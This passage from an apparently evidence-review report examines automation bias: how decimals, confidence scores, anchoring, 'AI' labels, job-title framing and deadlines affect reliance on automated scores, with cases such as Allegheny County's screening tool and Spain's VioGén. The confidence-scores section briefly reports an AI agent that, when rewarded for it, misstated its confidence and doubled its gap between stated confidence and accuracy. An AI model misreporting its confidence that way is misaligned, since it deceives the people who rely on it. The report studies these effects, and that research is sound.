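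This is some evidence against the idea that extra digits make automated scores persuasive. But each condition had only about 28 people, and the program looked up prices rather than giving advice. Research on AI recommendations supports the idea. *When do you trust AI?* (2021) reports five studies in which precise numbers made consumers view an AI system's recommendations more favourably and feel more inclined to act on them, though the effect depended on how accurate the system's information was.

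The most direct test of decimal places comes from Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*. They built mock websites that asked 3,422 people about their health and then told each person their lifetime risk of kidney cancer. The websites chose the figure at random, showing either 2 per cent or a nearby figure with decimals, such as 2.1, 2.13 or 2.133 per cent. People remembered the whole number better and found it very slightly more believable. When they compared two of the figures side by side, most considered them equally believable.

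At least one study has varied the decimal places of an automated score, and the extra digits did not make people believe it more. But its participants had no decision to make and no evidence that could have contradicted the score. No experiment appears to have varied only the decimal places of an automated score and then counted how many wrong scores people followed. The claim that decimals cause over-reliance is therefore extrapolated from studies of construction dates and DVD drives, and the nearest test does not support it.

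A score may influence people more because it is a number than because of its exact digits. In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 experiments on choices in which some considerations were given as numbers and others were not. They conclude that people fixate on what has been quantified, which biases their decisions. A claims handler faces this kind of choice when weighing "72.5 per cent" against a letter from the claimant's doctor.

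### Confidence scores, right and wrong

Some systems also report how sure they are of an answer. This could help people decide when to override the system, but only if the confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *The Confidence Game* (2026) gives an example of how this can fail. An AI agent answered multiple-choice maths questions with an average stated confidence of 82 per cent and was right 73 per cent of the time. In a delegation game that rewarded it for misstating its confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled. Among answers with a stated confidence of 90 per cent or more, users would have seen much the same figure in both settings, but accuracy was 87 per cent outside the game and 74 per cent inside it.

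In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when an AI system's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Their 184 participants answered 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers, before and after seeing a suggestion from a simulated AI system. The system was right on half the puzzles and described its confidence in words, as high, medium or low. Its confidence was calibrated on eight puzzles (high for a right suggestion, low for a wrong one), reversed on seven, and medium on five.

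Suggestions with calibrated confidence raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points, compared with 2 points for miscalibrated confidence, which could be chance. The researchers measured automation bias by comparing how often people gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion with how often they kept it. People gave up roughly 14 right answers for every 100 they kept when confidence was calibrated, and 46 when it was miscalibrated. They also rejected right suggestions far more often when confidence was miscalibrated.

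People may simply have followed the confidence label, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. This is a simpler explanation than calibration itself protecting them, because in this design a wrong suggestion with high confidence is always miscalibrated and one with low confidence is always calibrated. The 46 and the 14 are therefore also the figures for high and low confidence.

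High confidence does not clearly meet this report's test for a cause of over-reliance either. If we treat the published ratios as simple odds, people who had started with the right answer accepted about 32 per cent of wrong suggestions when confidence was high, up from about 12 per cent when it was low. Among people who had started with the wrong answer, acceptance of right suggestions rose from about 14 to 65 per cent. High confidence therefore increased deference most where deferring was correct. These comparisons are uncertain, because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and the puzzles with high-confidence suggestions may have differed from the others. The confidence labels were words, so the experiment did not test the effect of decimal places.

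Other findings on confidence are mixed. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which the confidence attached to each prediction barely affected trust, while the system's overall accuracy mattered more. Fregosi and colleagues cite Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), who found that exaggerating a system's confidence can sometimes make its users more accurate. That makes sense where people would otherwise ignore good advice. An underconfident system may even help people match their own confidence to their accuracy. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 people judged images with an AI system's help and then without it, and working with a miscalibrated system improved this match.

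### Numbers seen first

*Anchoring* is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have already seen, even when they doubt that number. In the classic procedure, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced in 1974, people say whether a quantity is larger or smaller than a given figure and then estimate the quantity. Zhang and Schwarz note that anchors have more influence when they seem relevant, but still have a weaker effect when they are implausible.

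One explanation is that people start from the anchor, adjust, and stop too soon. Suppose a claims handler sees a score of 72.5 per cent, suspects that the system exaggerates, and settles on 60. If the file alone would have led her to 40, she has moved 20 of the 32.5 points towards the score, a weight of advice of about 0.6, while believing she was being sceptical. Nobody can detect this from her records, because they don't include an estimate made without the score. Most experiments ask people for their own answer before showing them the advice. That answer also acts as an anchor, so experiments may understate the effect in offices where people see the score first.

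People's estimates may stay closer to a precise anchor than to a round one. Janiszewski and Uy (2008) suggested that people adjust in smaller steps from a figure like $29.75 than from $30, so the same number of steps leaves them closer to where they started. The DVD experiment counts against this as a full explanation, because a computer's $29.75 should have prompted the same small steps as a retailer's.

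Seeing a number can also move people's estimates away from it. In another of Zhang and Schwarz's experiments, students guessed the shooting percentage of the basketball player ranked 108th in the league. Students with no other information guessed 42 per cent on average, while those who knew that the fifth-ranked player made about 50 per cent of his shots guessed about 33 per cent. The second group seem to have used the fifth-ranked player's figure to judge how steeply shooting percentages fell with rank.

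An anchor, like fluent prose, makes people more likely to accept a score whether it is right or wrong. It favours wrong scores more only if it also keeps people from noticing the evidence against them, and these experiments gave people little such evidence.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did have such evidence. They decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to predict whether the authorities will later remove a child from home or receive another call about the child. The tool shows a whole number from 1 to 20. Each number covers a twentieth of cases, so a score of 20 puts a case in the riskiest twentieth but does not mean harm is certain.

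The tool also marks a case on screen as a "mandatory" investigation if its predicted risk of removal scores 18 or more. Staff need a supervisor's approval to decline such a case, but not one that scores 17.

For a time, a software fault fed the tool wrong inputs, often zeros where a family had a recorded history. Most of the scores were still correct or nearly correct, but some were badly off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores staff saw and the decisions they made. The data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

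Staff did pay attention to the tool. The county investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it introduced the tool, but its choices afterwards matched the scores more closely. Yet staff were less likely to follow scores that were wrong. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases marked mandatory, but 57 per cent of those the fault had marked by mistake. Among cases showing a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Their judgement seems to have been good, since more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated cases in that range.

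People seem to resist errors in one direction more than the other. Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low, and did so clearly only in the top range. A study cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found a different pattern among judges in Maryland. When human errors produced wrong sentencing recommendations, judges tended to discount those that were too harsh but follow those that were too lenient for violent offences.

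Besides seeing the score, the hotline staff had heard the call, which the tool did not use, and they could open the county's records, which still showed the history that the tool had read as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The fault was therefore unusually easy to catch. If the records had been wrong, the score would have matched them, and staff could have caught the mistake only from the call.

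The study also uses past decisions and has no comparison group that handled the same calls without a score. It can't show how many of the wrongly marked 57 per cent the staff would have investigated anyway, perhaps because of something the caller said. The recalculated score is only a prediction, so departing from it isn't necessarily a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether newer staff, who have never screened calls without a score, would do as well.

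## Signs of authority

The hotline staff in Allegheny County used a scoring tool their employer had chosen, and the screen marked some cases as "mandatory" investigations. People may follow a score because of signals like these, even if they would doubt the same number from another source.

An *authority cue* is a sign, separate from the content of a message, that its source deserves belief. Automated systems come with three main kinds. A *source label* names what produced the output, such as "algorithm", "AI" or "expert". An *institutional endorsement* shows that an organisation supports the system, as when a hospital installs it or a ministry writes it into police procedure. A *role* presents the system as holding a human position, such as guide, colleague or employee.

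Deferring to a sign of authority is different from trusting a known record. A claims handler who has seen a fraud score turn out right in 900 of 1,000 cases knows roughly how far to trust it, but one who knows only that it comes from "an advanced AI model" has to guess. That guess may be sensible, because the insurer has presumably tested the model it bought, so its endorsement is second-hand evidence of a record the handler has never seen. The endorsement is poor evidence if the insurer chose the model because it was cheap.

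The word "AI" can accompany both right and wrong scores, as fluent prose can. It therefore causes over-reliance only if it has some further effect, such as making the handler feel no urge to open the file. Researchers can test for such an effect by giving people the same outputs under different labels.

### Preference for algorithms and avoidance of them

In one experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate that supposedly came from an algorithm or from other people, and then guessed again. The weight of advice, where 1 means fully adopting the estimate, averaged 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. People also gave more weight to supposedly algorithmic advice when forecasting how popular songs would be and whether two people would be attracted to each other.

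In *Algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found apparent under-reliance on a statistical model. Participants chose whether to stake a bonus on the model's forecasts or on a person's (usually their own), for instance of how well MBA students would do. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts and learned the results were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it forecast better than the person.

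The two findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues never told participants how well the algorithm had done, and most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who knew nothing about the model's performance were happy to choose it. People seem to start with a good opinion of algorithms, then lower it more sharply after seeing a mistake than they would for a person.

This reaction can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the reviewer from the thousand cases, who is right 80 per cent of the time, sees the score used on ten cases. The score is right 90 per cent of the time, so the chance that she sees at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If one mistake is enough to stop her trusting the score, she will probably end up ignoring a system that is right more often than she is. But many offices never find out about mistakes. A bank that refuses a loan doesn't learn whether the applicant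 would have repaid it, so nothing corrects the staff's good opinion of the score.

The experiments also differed in what they compared algorithms with. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with other people, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when participants had to choose between its estimate and their own. National security staff who made forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. In Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), radiologists also gave an AI system's predictions too little weight, and on average the predictions did not improve their performance.

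*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) found that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, such as giving dating advice, than for tasks that seem objective. The boundary can't be very firm, since Logg and colleagues found that people preferred algorithms for judging romantic attraction.

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked 1,500 people to estimate the number of people in photographs of crowds, with advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or from a crowd of other people. As the task got harder, participants relied more on the algorithm than on the crowd. But they also discounted inaccurate advice more strongly when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. A label with these two effects does not cause over-reliance in this report's sense.

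The two older studies do not show over-reliance either. In one, the advice about a person's weight was close to the truth, so participants who moved further towards it became more accurate. In the other, by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants turned down a better forecaster, which is under-reliance.

### The robot in the smoke

A much-cited experiment seems to show people following a machine that had just failed in front of them. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead 26 participants, one at a time, to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot took a detour through the wrong room. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When participants came out, the robot had a lit sign identifying it as an emergency guide and was pointing towards an exit they had not used before.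 All 26 followed the robot, although they could have left by the way they came in.

The experiment can't show that people followed the robot because of its role, since everyone saw the same robot with the same sign. An illuminated arrow on the wall might have worked just as well. The participants also knew they were in a university study, and may have assumed that nobody would let a robot lead them into a fire. Poor navigation on the way to a meeting room is also only weak evidence that a robot doesn't know where the emergency exits are.

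The robot's directions in the main experiment were also not clearly wrong. In a follow-up, the robot made a clear mistake by pointing to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still failed to leave by the way they had come in. This is closer to over-reliance, but it involved only a handful of people, and those who stood still in the smoky corridor were not obeying the robot. An alarm also leaves people little time to consider their guide's record, which may be why the visible mistake reduced reliance less here than in Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting tasks.

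### The same output under different labels

More recent experiments have larger samples and proper comparison groups, and several find that the label makes little difference. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some saw a label saying that an AI model wrote the message, some saw a label saying that a human expert wrote it, and some saw no label. The messages were about equally persuasive in all three groups. According to Hedrih's *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (2026), the messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and most participants believed the labels.

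*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) used a task with correct answers, so mistakes could be counted, which wasn't possible with opinions on policy. The 295 participants judged whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated. Each face appeared beside a prediction, supposedly from AI or from people, that was right exactly half the time.

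| Supposed source | Followed correct guidance (of 40) | Followed incorrect guidance (of 40) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 30.5 | 17.9 | 66% |
| People | 30.2 | 16.7 | 67% |

Participants followed AI guidance slightly more often than human guidance, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Pearson and colleagues seem too generous in also concluding that people used the guidance strategically, since they followed it more often when it was right. People in an earlier study who had no guidance were right about 67 per cent of the time, so they would have agreed with about 27 of the 40 correct predictions and 13 of the 40 incorrect ones without seeing them. The guidance added three or four agreements to those figures when it was right and about four when it was wrong. Wrong guidance apparently swayed participants about as much as right guidance did, whether it was labelled as AI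 or human.

Attitudes to AI may matter more than the label. In the AI group, people with less negative views of AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones, while trust in other people showed no such link in the human group. This is only a correlation, and people can badly misjudge how much they rely on guidance. Participants who said they had "always" used it followed it for about 50 of the 80 faces.

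*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a label can keep people from correcting a mistake. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's five-part answer, a list of which parts were correct, and a grade of 5 out of 10 that supposedly came from a colleague or an AI system. For some teachers, the answer had four correct parts and deserved an 8, so the grade was too harsh; for others, it had only one and deserved a 2, so the grade was too lenient. Each teacher then graded the answer, and the researchers measured how far that grade was from the deserved one.

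| The grade of 5 was | Deserved grade | Average error, colleague label | Average error, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected less of a harsh mistake when they thought an AI system had made it. The score of 5 was 3 points too low. On average, teachers corrected a little over half of the mistake when the score was labelled as a colleague's and a little under half when it was labelled as an AI system's. Goulas and colleagues report that the remaining error was 22 per cent larger with the AI label, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The raw averages differ by about 14 per cent.

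The label made no detectable difference for lenient grades, so EducationHQ's headline, *Teachers more likely to trust AI than humans even when it’s wrong*, is too broad. But the estimate for lenient grades is imprecise, with an interval wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. The best evidence that the two effects differ is an analysis of both groups together, in which the difference between them was statistically significant.

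The teachers could have caught the mistake from the list of correct parts, so this comes close to over-reliance in the strict sense. But every grade in the experiment was wrong, so we can't tell from these data whether the AI label also made teachers readier to accept correct grades.

It is also unclear why the label had this effect. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh AI grader seemed more able, which made teachers reluctant to correct it. The teachers' ratings do not fit this explanation well, because they rated the AI as less able than a colleague whether it was harsh or lenient, though the gap was smaller when it was harsh. They also gave these ratings after grading the work. In Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026), Megalokonomou calls the gap between what teachers said about AI and how they behaved the most surprising finding.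 Some teachers may have assumed that the software was applying a stricter official marking scheme, in which case they were deferring to an institution they imagined was behind it.

### AI "employees"

Some companies now give their AI systems names, job titles and a place on the organisational chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary paper from Boston University and the Boston Consulting Group, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the people who check the systems' work. Of the 1,261 human-resources and finance managers they surveyed, 23 per cent said their organisation already listed AI agents on its chart.

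In the experiment, 813 of these managers each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. The documents were the same in every group, but one group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, another that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and another that a human employee called Alex had. The researchers scored the reviews with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors.

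Across all the managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. An effect appeared only among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their organisation charts. In that subgroup, calling the system an employee instead of a tool lowered F1 from 0.44 to about 0.37, a drop of 16 per cent. Managers caught a smaller share of the errors, and a smaller share of their flags were correct, so they were worse at telling good passages from bad ones, not just more lenient. The human employee label did not produce a similar drop.

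Managers in the subgroup were also more likely to ask for someone else to review the documents (about 72 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the tool label), although an unnecessary request cost them money. Out of 100 points of responsibility, they assigned about 9 fewer to themselves and about 8 more to the AI system. If they had believed that ALEX-3 was good at its job, they would have had little reason to pay for a second opinion. In an interview for HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles describes the attitude as "it's already not my job". Giving a system a role may therefore lead reviewers to over-rely on it without making it seem more credible, because they hand over the checking along with the drafting.

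There are reasons to be cautious about this result. If the 23 per cent figure held among the 813, the subgroup had only about 60 people under each label. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign managers to companies, and companies with AI agents on their charts differ from others in size and industry, though neither difference seemed to explain the result. The descriptions also varied in more than the role. ALEX-3 had been on the manager's team for six months, while the manager had only "recently started using" the AI tool. Six months in a job suggests a satisfactory record, and a test of authority cues should hold that constant.

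BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026), a summary on the consulting firm's website, reports that managers who reviewed an AI employee's work "caught 18% fewer errors". The summary omits that the effect was confined to a subgroup.

### Spain's police risk score

In all these experiments, the cue was a sentence or two on a screen. By contrast, VioGén, the system Spanish police use to protect women who report violence by a partner or former partner, is backed by a government ministry. Since its launch in 2007, officers have answered a fixed list of questions, such as whether the man has a criminal record, has breached court orders, or has attacked other people or animals in the past year. The system turns the answers into a risk level, which determines how much protection the woman gets. Women at higher risk can get regular patrols near their home and a place in a shelter.

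The police's *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020) presents the assessment as an aid to the officer's decision. But according to a poster by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues, officers could only raise the risk level, not lower it. The poster describes forms that appear to belong to an earlier protocol, so the rule may have changed since.

Officers rarely use even this limited power. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by Eticas, reports that they keep the automatic score in 95 per cent of cases. Eticas, a foundation that examines algorithms, had been offering the ministry a free, confidential internal audit since 2018. The ministry welcomed the idea but did not act, so in 2021 Eticas began an external audit using reverse engineering and interviews. Of the women it interviewed, 80 per cent reported problems with VioGén and only 35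 per cent knew their own risk score. According to a newspaper report in the AI Incident Database, the government has refused to open the algorithm to outside audit and has not released comprehensive data on how well it works.

The system is still in use. The Ministerio del Interior issued a new protocol in January 2025, *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), and has since launched an updated platform, VioGén 2. Cases used to be assigned one of five risk levels, the lowest of which was "not appreciated". There are now four (low, medium, high and extreme), each with compulsory protection measures, according to the ministry's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025). A March 2026 notice in Spain's state gazette, the BOE (2026), describes the software as a basic instrument for assessing the risk of new assaults and adjusting police protection. Nobody appears to have published an override rate under the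 new protocol, so the 95 per cent figure applies to the old one.

Officers may have kept the score because of its authority, because it was right, or because they had no time to question it. Part of the 95 per cent may also come from the rule itself. Suppose that in 1,000 cases officers would privately choose a higher level in 50, a lower one in 100, and the same one in 850. If they can only raise the level, the records will show 950 scores kept, although officers agreed with only 850. Officers also supply the answers that produce the score. An officer who is worried about a woman can answer a doubtful question in the way that raises her level, and the records will count the result as agreement.

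The score may also have been right most of the time. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) reports reasonable performance figures for VioGén, but also several "low-risk" cases that ended in the killing of women or children. Those deaths do not by themselves prove that the scores were assigned carelessly. If 100,000 women each had a 1 in 20,000 chance of being killed, a low score might be reasonable for all of them, and about five would still be killed. Successes are also hard to count, because a woman with a high score gets protection, and if it works, her score looks like a false alarm.

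Lack of time is a plausible reason for officers to rely on VioGén's scores, since the government built the system to help police with limited resources decide which cases were most urgent. Raising a risk level also commits the force to more work, and an officer may worry about who takes the blame. AlgorithmWatch reports critics' complaints that officers are seldom trained in gender-based violence and that some rely on the software blindly. This could be a sign that they defer to its authority, but an officer without training has little basis for disagreeing and might follow any source that gave an answer.

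The 95 per cent is therefore weak evidence for any of the three explanations. Better evidence would come from having officers record their own level before they see the score. If the two usually matched, authority would explain little of the agreement. If officers often disagreed with the score and then gave way, the ministry could check whether they did so mainly on busy shifts, which would point to lack of time.

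Officers can also depart from the score without much thought. In September 2020 Spain's National Court held the ministry liable for failing to protect a woman who had reported her husband to the Civil Guard. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) recounts that the algorithm had rated her risk as low, but the officers recorded it as "not appreciated" without making further inquiries.

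## Deadlines on a single decision

Spanish police officers may keep VioGén's risk levels because they have no time to question them. *Time pressure* here means a time limit on a single decision, such as 30 seconds to accept or reject a suggested payout. A daily quota of claims doesn't count, because a claims handler can spend ten minutes on a suspicious claim and make up the time on easy ones.

### How a deadline could increase over-reliance

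The stress of a deadline narrows people's attention, so they use less of the information in front of them, according to the review of earlier research in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024).

Under a deadline, people who start from the system's number and adjust away from it also stop adjusting sooner. The claims handler who saw a score of 72.5 per cent and adjusted down to 60 would reach only about 66 in half the time, if she adjusts at a steady pace. The file alone would have led her to 40, so the weight she gives the score rises from about 0.6 to 0.8. When her time runs out, she has to enter a figure, and the score on the screen is an easy one to use.

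Stopping early can be reasonable. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) describes a model in which people adjust too little because they give up some accuracy to save time. If another minute of thought would move the handler's estimate by one point, she may do better to spend that minute on the next claim.

Unlike fluent prose or the label "AI", a deadline should increase acceptance of wrong scores more than of right ones. Suppose a handler can catch a wrong score only by finding a letter in the file that contradicts it. She finds the letter 80 per cent of the time when unhurried and 50 per cent under a deadline, and she accepts any score she finds nothing against. The deadline then raises the share of wrong scores she accepts from 20 to 50 per cent. It doesn't change the share of right scores she accepts, because those files contain no such letter.

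This reasoning assumes that she sees the score first. If she has already written down her own answer, she can fall back on that when time runs out, and a deadline might make her follow the score less. Deadlines should therefore increase reliance on the score most when people see it before making their own judgment.

### Prescribing for aliens

Swaroop and colleagues tested both predictions with logic puzzles. Online participants played doctors who had to choose a medicine for a sick alien, using its symptoms and a set of rules. One alien was thirsty, vomiting and bloated, with a migraine and brain fog. The rules allowed either vitamins or tranquillisers, but tranquillisers were the better answer because they addressed more of the symptoms. The screen showed everything needed to solve the puzzle, so participants could catch a bad recommendation.

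An AI system recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent, and a wrong one 20 per cent. Swaroop and colleagues counted a participant's answer as over-reliance when it matched an inferior or wrong recommendation. Some participants saw the recommendation along with the puzzle, and others saw it only after giving a first answer.

To create time pressure, the researchers showed a 60-second countdown for each alien and another for the whole session. Participants could overrun the 60 seconds, but the numbers then turned red. In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with the timers on in every other block. In the second, 316 people worked through a single 20-minute block, either with or without the timers.

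| Experiment | Recommendation appeared | Over-reliance, no timers | Over-reliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | With the puzzle | 51% | 56% |
| 1 | After a first answer | 37% | 42% |
| 2 | With the puzzle | 41% | 59% |
| 2 | After a first answer | 36% | 44% |

The increase from 51 to 56 per cent in the first experiment could easily be chance. But people who had worked with timers kept up their fast pace after the timers disappeared, so the blocks without timers were not a reliable comparison. The second experiment avoided this problem, and its timers clearly increased over-reliance among people who saw the recommendation with the puzzle.

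The evidence on order is weaker. In the second experiment, over-reliance rose by 18 points with timers when the recommendation came with the puzzle, and by 8 points when it came after a first answer. Based on the published standard errors, this 10-point difference has a standard error of about 9 points, so it could be chance. In the first experiment, both increases were 5 points. Another group saw the recommendation early on some puzzles, late on others and not at all on the rest. In the second experiment, this group's over-reliance was 50 per cent without timers and 44 per cent with them.

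The timers also gave participants a better reason to follow the system. People with no AI help scored 66 per cent without timers and 51 per cent with them (an inferior medicine earned half credit), while the system's recommendations scored 70 per cent. The system's advantage over unaided people grew from 4 points to 19. Among people who saw the recommendation with the puzzle, accuracy fell only from 77 to 74 per cent, while the average time per puzzle fell from 76 seconds to 41. At those averages, 20 minutes of work would earn credit for about 12 puzzles without timers and 22 with them. A clinic with a long queue might accept that trade if its mistakes were easy to correct.

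The researchers measured only accuracy, speed and over-reliance, so it is unclear whether the timers also made people accept more of the best recommendations. Even when timed, the half of participants who followed the fewest poor recommendations were more accurate than the system alone.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

These participants had no training in alien medicine. By contrast, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts on a task from the experts' regular work, estimating what percentage of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells. More than half had over 15 years' experience. All 28 judged 20 images alone, then the same images two weeks later with an AI system's estimates on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

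The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7 per cent, an expert who had been right alone followed the system to the wrong side of the line. Nineteen of these negative consultations happened with the countdown and 19 without it. (In another 29 cases, the system led an expert from the wrong side to the right one.)

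The countdown did not make negative consultations more frequent in this sample. But with so few cases, the true rate under the countdown could have been about 4 percentage points higher or lower than the rate without it. An increase from 7 to 10 per cent would matter to a hospital, and this experiment could easily have missed it.

Average reliance on the system rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. This measure equals the weight of advice whenever the final estimate lies between the expert's first estimate and the system's. The increase is small enough to be consistent with the unchanged number of negative consultations. If the system and the expert are 20 points apart, an increase of 0.06 shifts the final estimate by only 1.2 points, which would seldom move it across the 25 per cent line.

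Even this modest increase may be partly an artefact, because any change in an estimate counts as reliance. Suppose a pathologist's first estimate is 30 per cent and the system's is 40. Two weeks later she ignores the system and says 34, because people's estimates vary from one occasion to the next. The formula gives her a reliance of 0.4. If she says 26 instead, it gives about 0.2, although she has moved away from the system's figure. A countdown that makes estimates more erratic could therefore raise measured reliance without increasing the system's influence.

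Rosbach and colleagues also used a regression that accounts for the direction of the change. The weight on the system's estimate was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, which is evidence of a real effect. But the experts apparently made their first estimates of the same images under time pressure too. Hurried first estimates predict later answers less well, which could also have shifted some of the weight to the system's estimate.

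The researchers suggest that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. When experts made a negative consultation, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. An earlier paper on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), reports that average reliance in these cases was also higher with the countdown, at 0.65 compared with 0.58. There were 19 cases with the countdown and 19 without it, so both differences could be due to chance. The size of the error also matters less if the only question is whether the sample passes 25 per cent, since estimates of 30 and 45 per cent lead to the same decision.

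Overall, the system probably protected these experts from the worst effects of the deadline. Working alone, they were off by an average of 13.6 points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the system's help, they were off by 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it. Even with the countdown, they were slightly more accurate using the system than they were working alone with no countdown.

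### A chatbot with hidden instructions

Participants in these experiments saw the system's answer whether they wanted it or not. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) instead gave people a chatbot they could consult or ignore. They were studying *cognitive surrender*, their term for "adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny". They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the result, as when using a calculator.

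The participants solved seven problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way. The researchers could therefore compare right and wrong advice on the same problems, and the result doesn't depend on how well the underlying model (GPT-4o) could solve them.

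People opened the chatbot on a little over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot got 46 per cent of the problems right, while those with access got 71 per cent right when it was accurate and 32 per cent right when it was faulty. People with access were also more confident on average, at 77 per cent compared with 65 per cent, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

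The 80 per cent figure overstates the harm done by the chatbot's wrong answers, because they were mistakes people tend to make unaided. Faulty advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points across all problems. If it harmed only the people who opened the chatbot, it led to about 27 fewer right answers per 100 consultations. Most of the other people who followed it would probably have been wrong anyway. The researchers also inferred a lack of scrutiny from people's answers, but those answers would look the same whether someone checked the chatbot's explanation carefully and was taken in by it or never read it.

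Study 2 added a deadline. Of the 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds for each problem and the other 257 had unlimited time. Everyone could consult the chatbot on all but one problem, which served as a baseline. Shaw and Nave expected the time limit to increase reliance.

| | No limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the problem without a chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Right answers on problems with a chatbot | 51.9% | 38.9% |
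| Problems on which people opened the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Right advice followed, once opened | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Wrong advice followed, once opened | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit made people less accurate with or without the chatbot, but it did not reliably make them consult the chatbot more or follow more of its wrong answers. They did both slightly less under the limit.

The larger drop was in how often people followed right advice, though the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. If that difference is real, the deadline made people worse at telling good advice from bad without making them more deferential. They may have needed longer to accept a right answer that contradicted their intuition than a wrong one that confirmed it.

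Secondary accounts that say the time limit "amplified" reliance in this study are therefore wrong. The paper's abstract uses that word for the gains from paying participants and giving them feedback. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary from the researchers' business school, does not make this claim.

A pooled analysis of all the studies may be another source of the confusion, because it can make a small increase in reliance under the time limit look large. It divides consultations of a faulty chatbot into "surrender" (following it), "offloading" (rejecting it and answering correctly) and failed overrides (rejecting it but still answering wrongly). Under the time limit, the odds of surrender relative to offloading were about three times as high, mostly because people who rejected the advice were less likely to work out the right answer. Offloading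 fell from about 18 per cent of these consultations to 6, while failed overrides rose from about 6 per cent to 14. The share in which people followed the chatbot rose only from about 76 per cent to 80, so if failed overrides count as resistance too, the odds of following it were only about a quarter higher.

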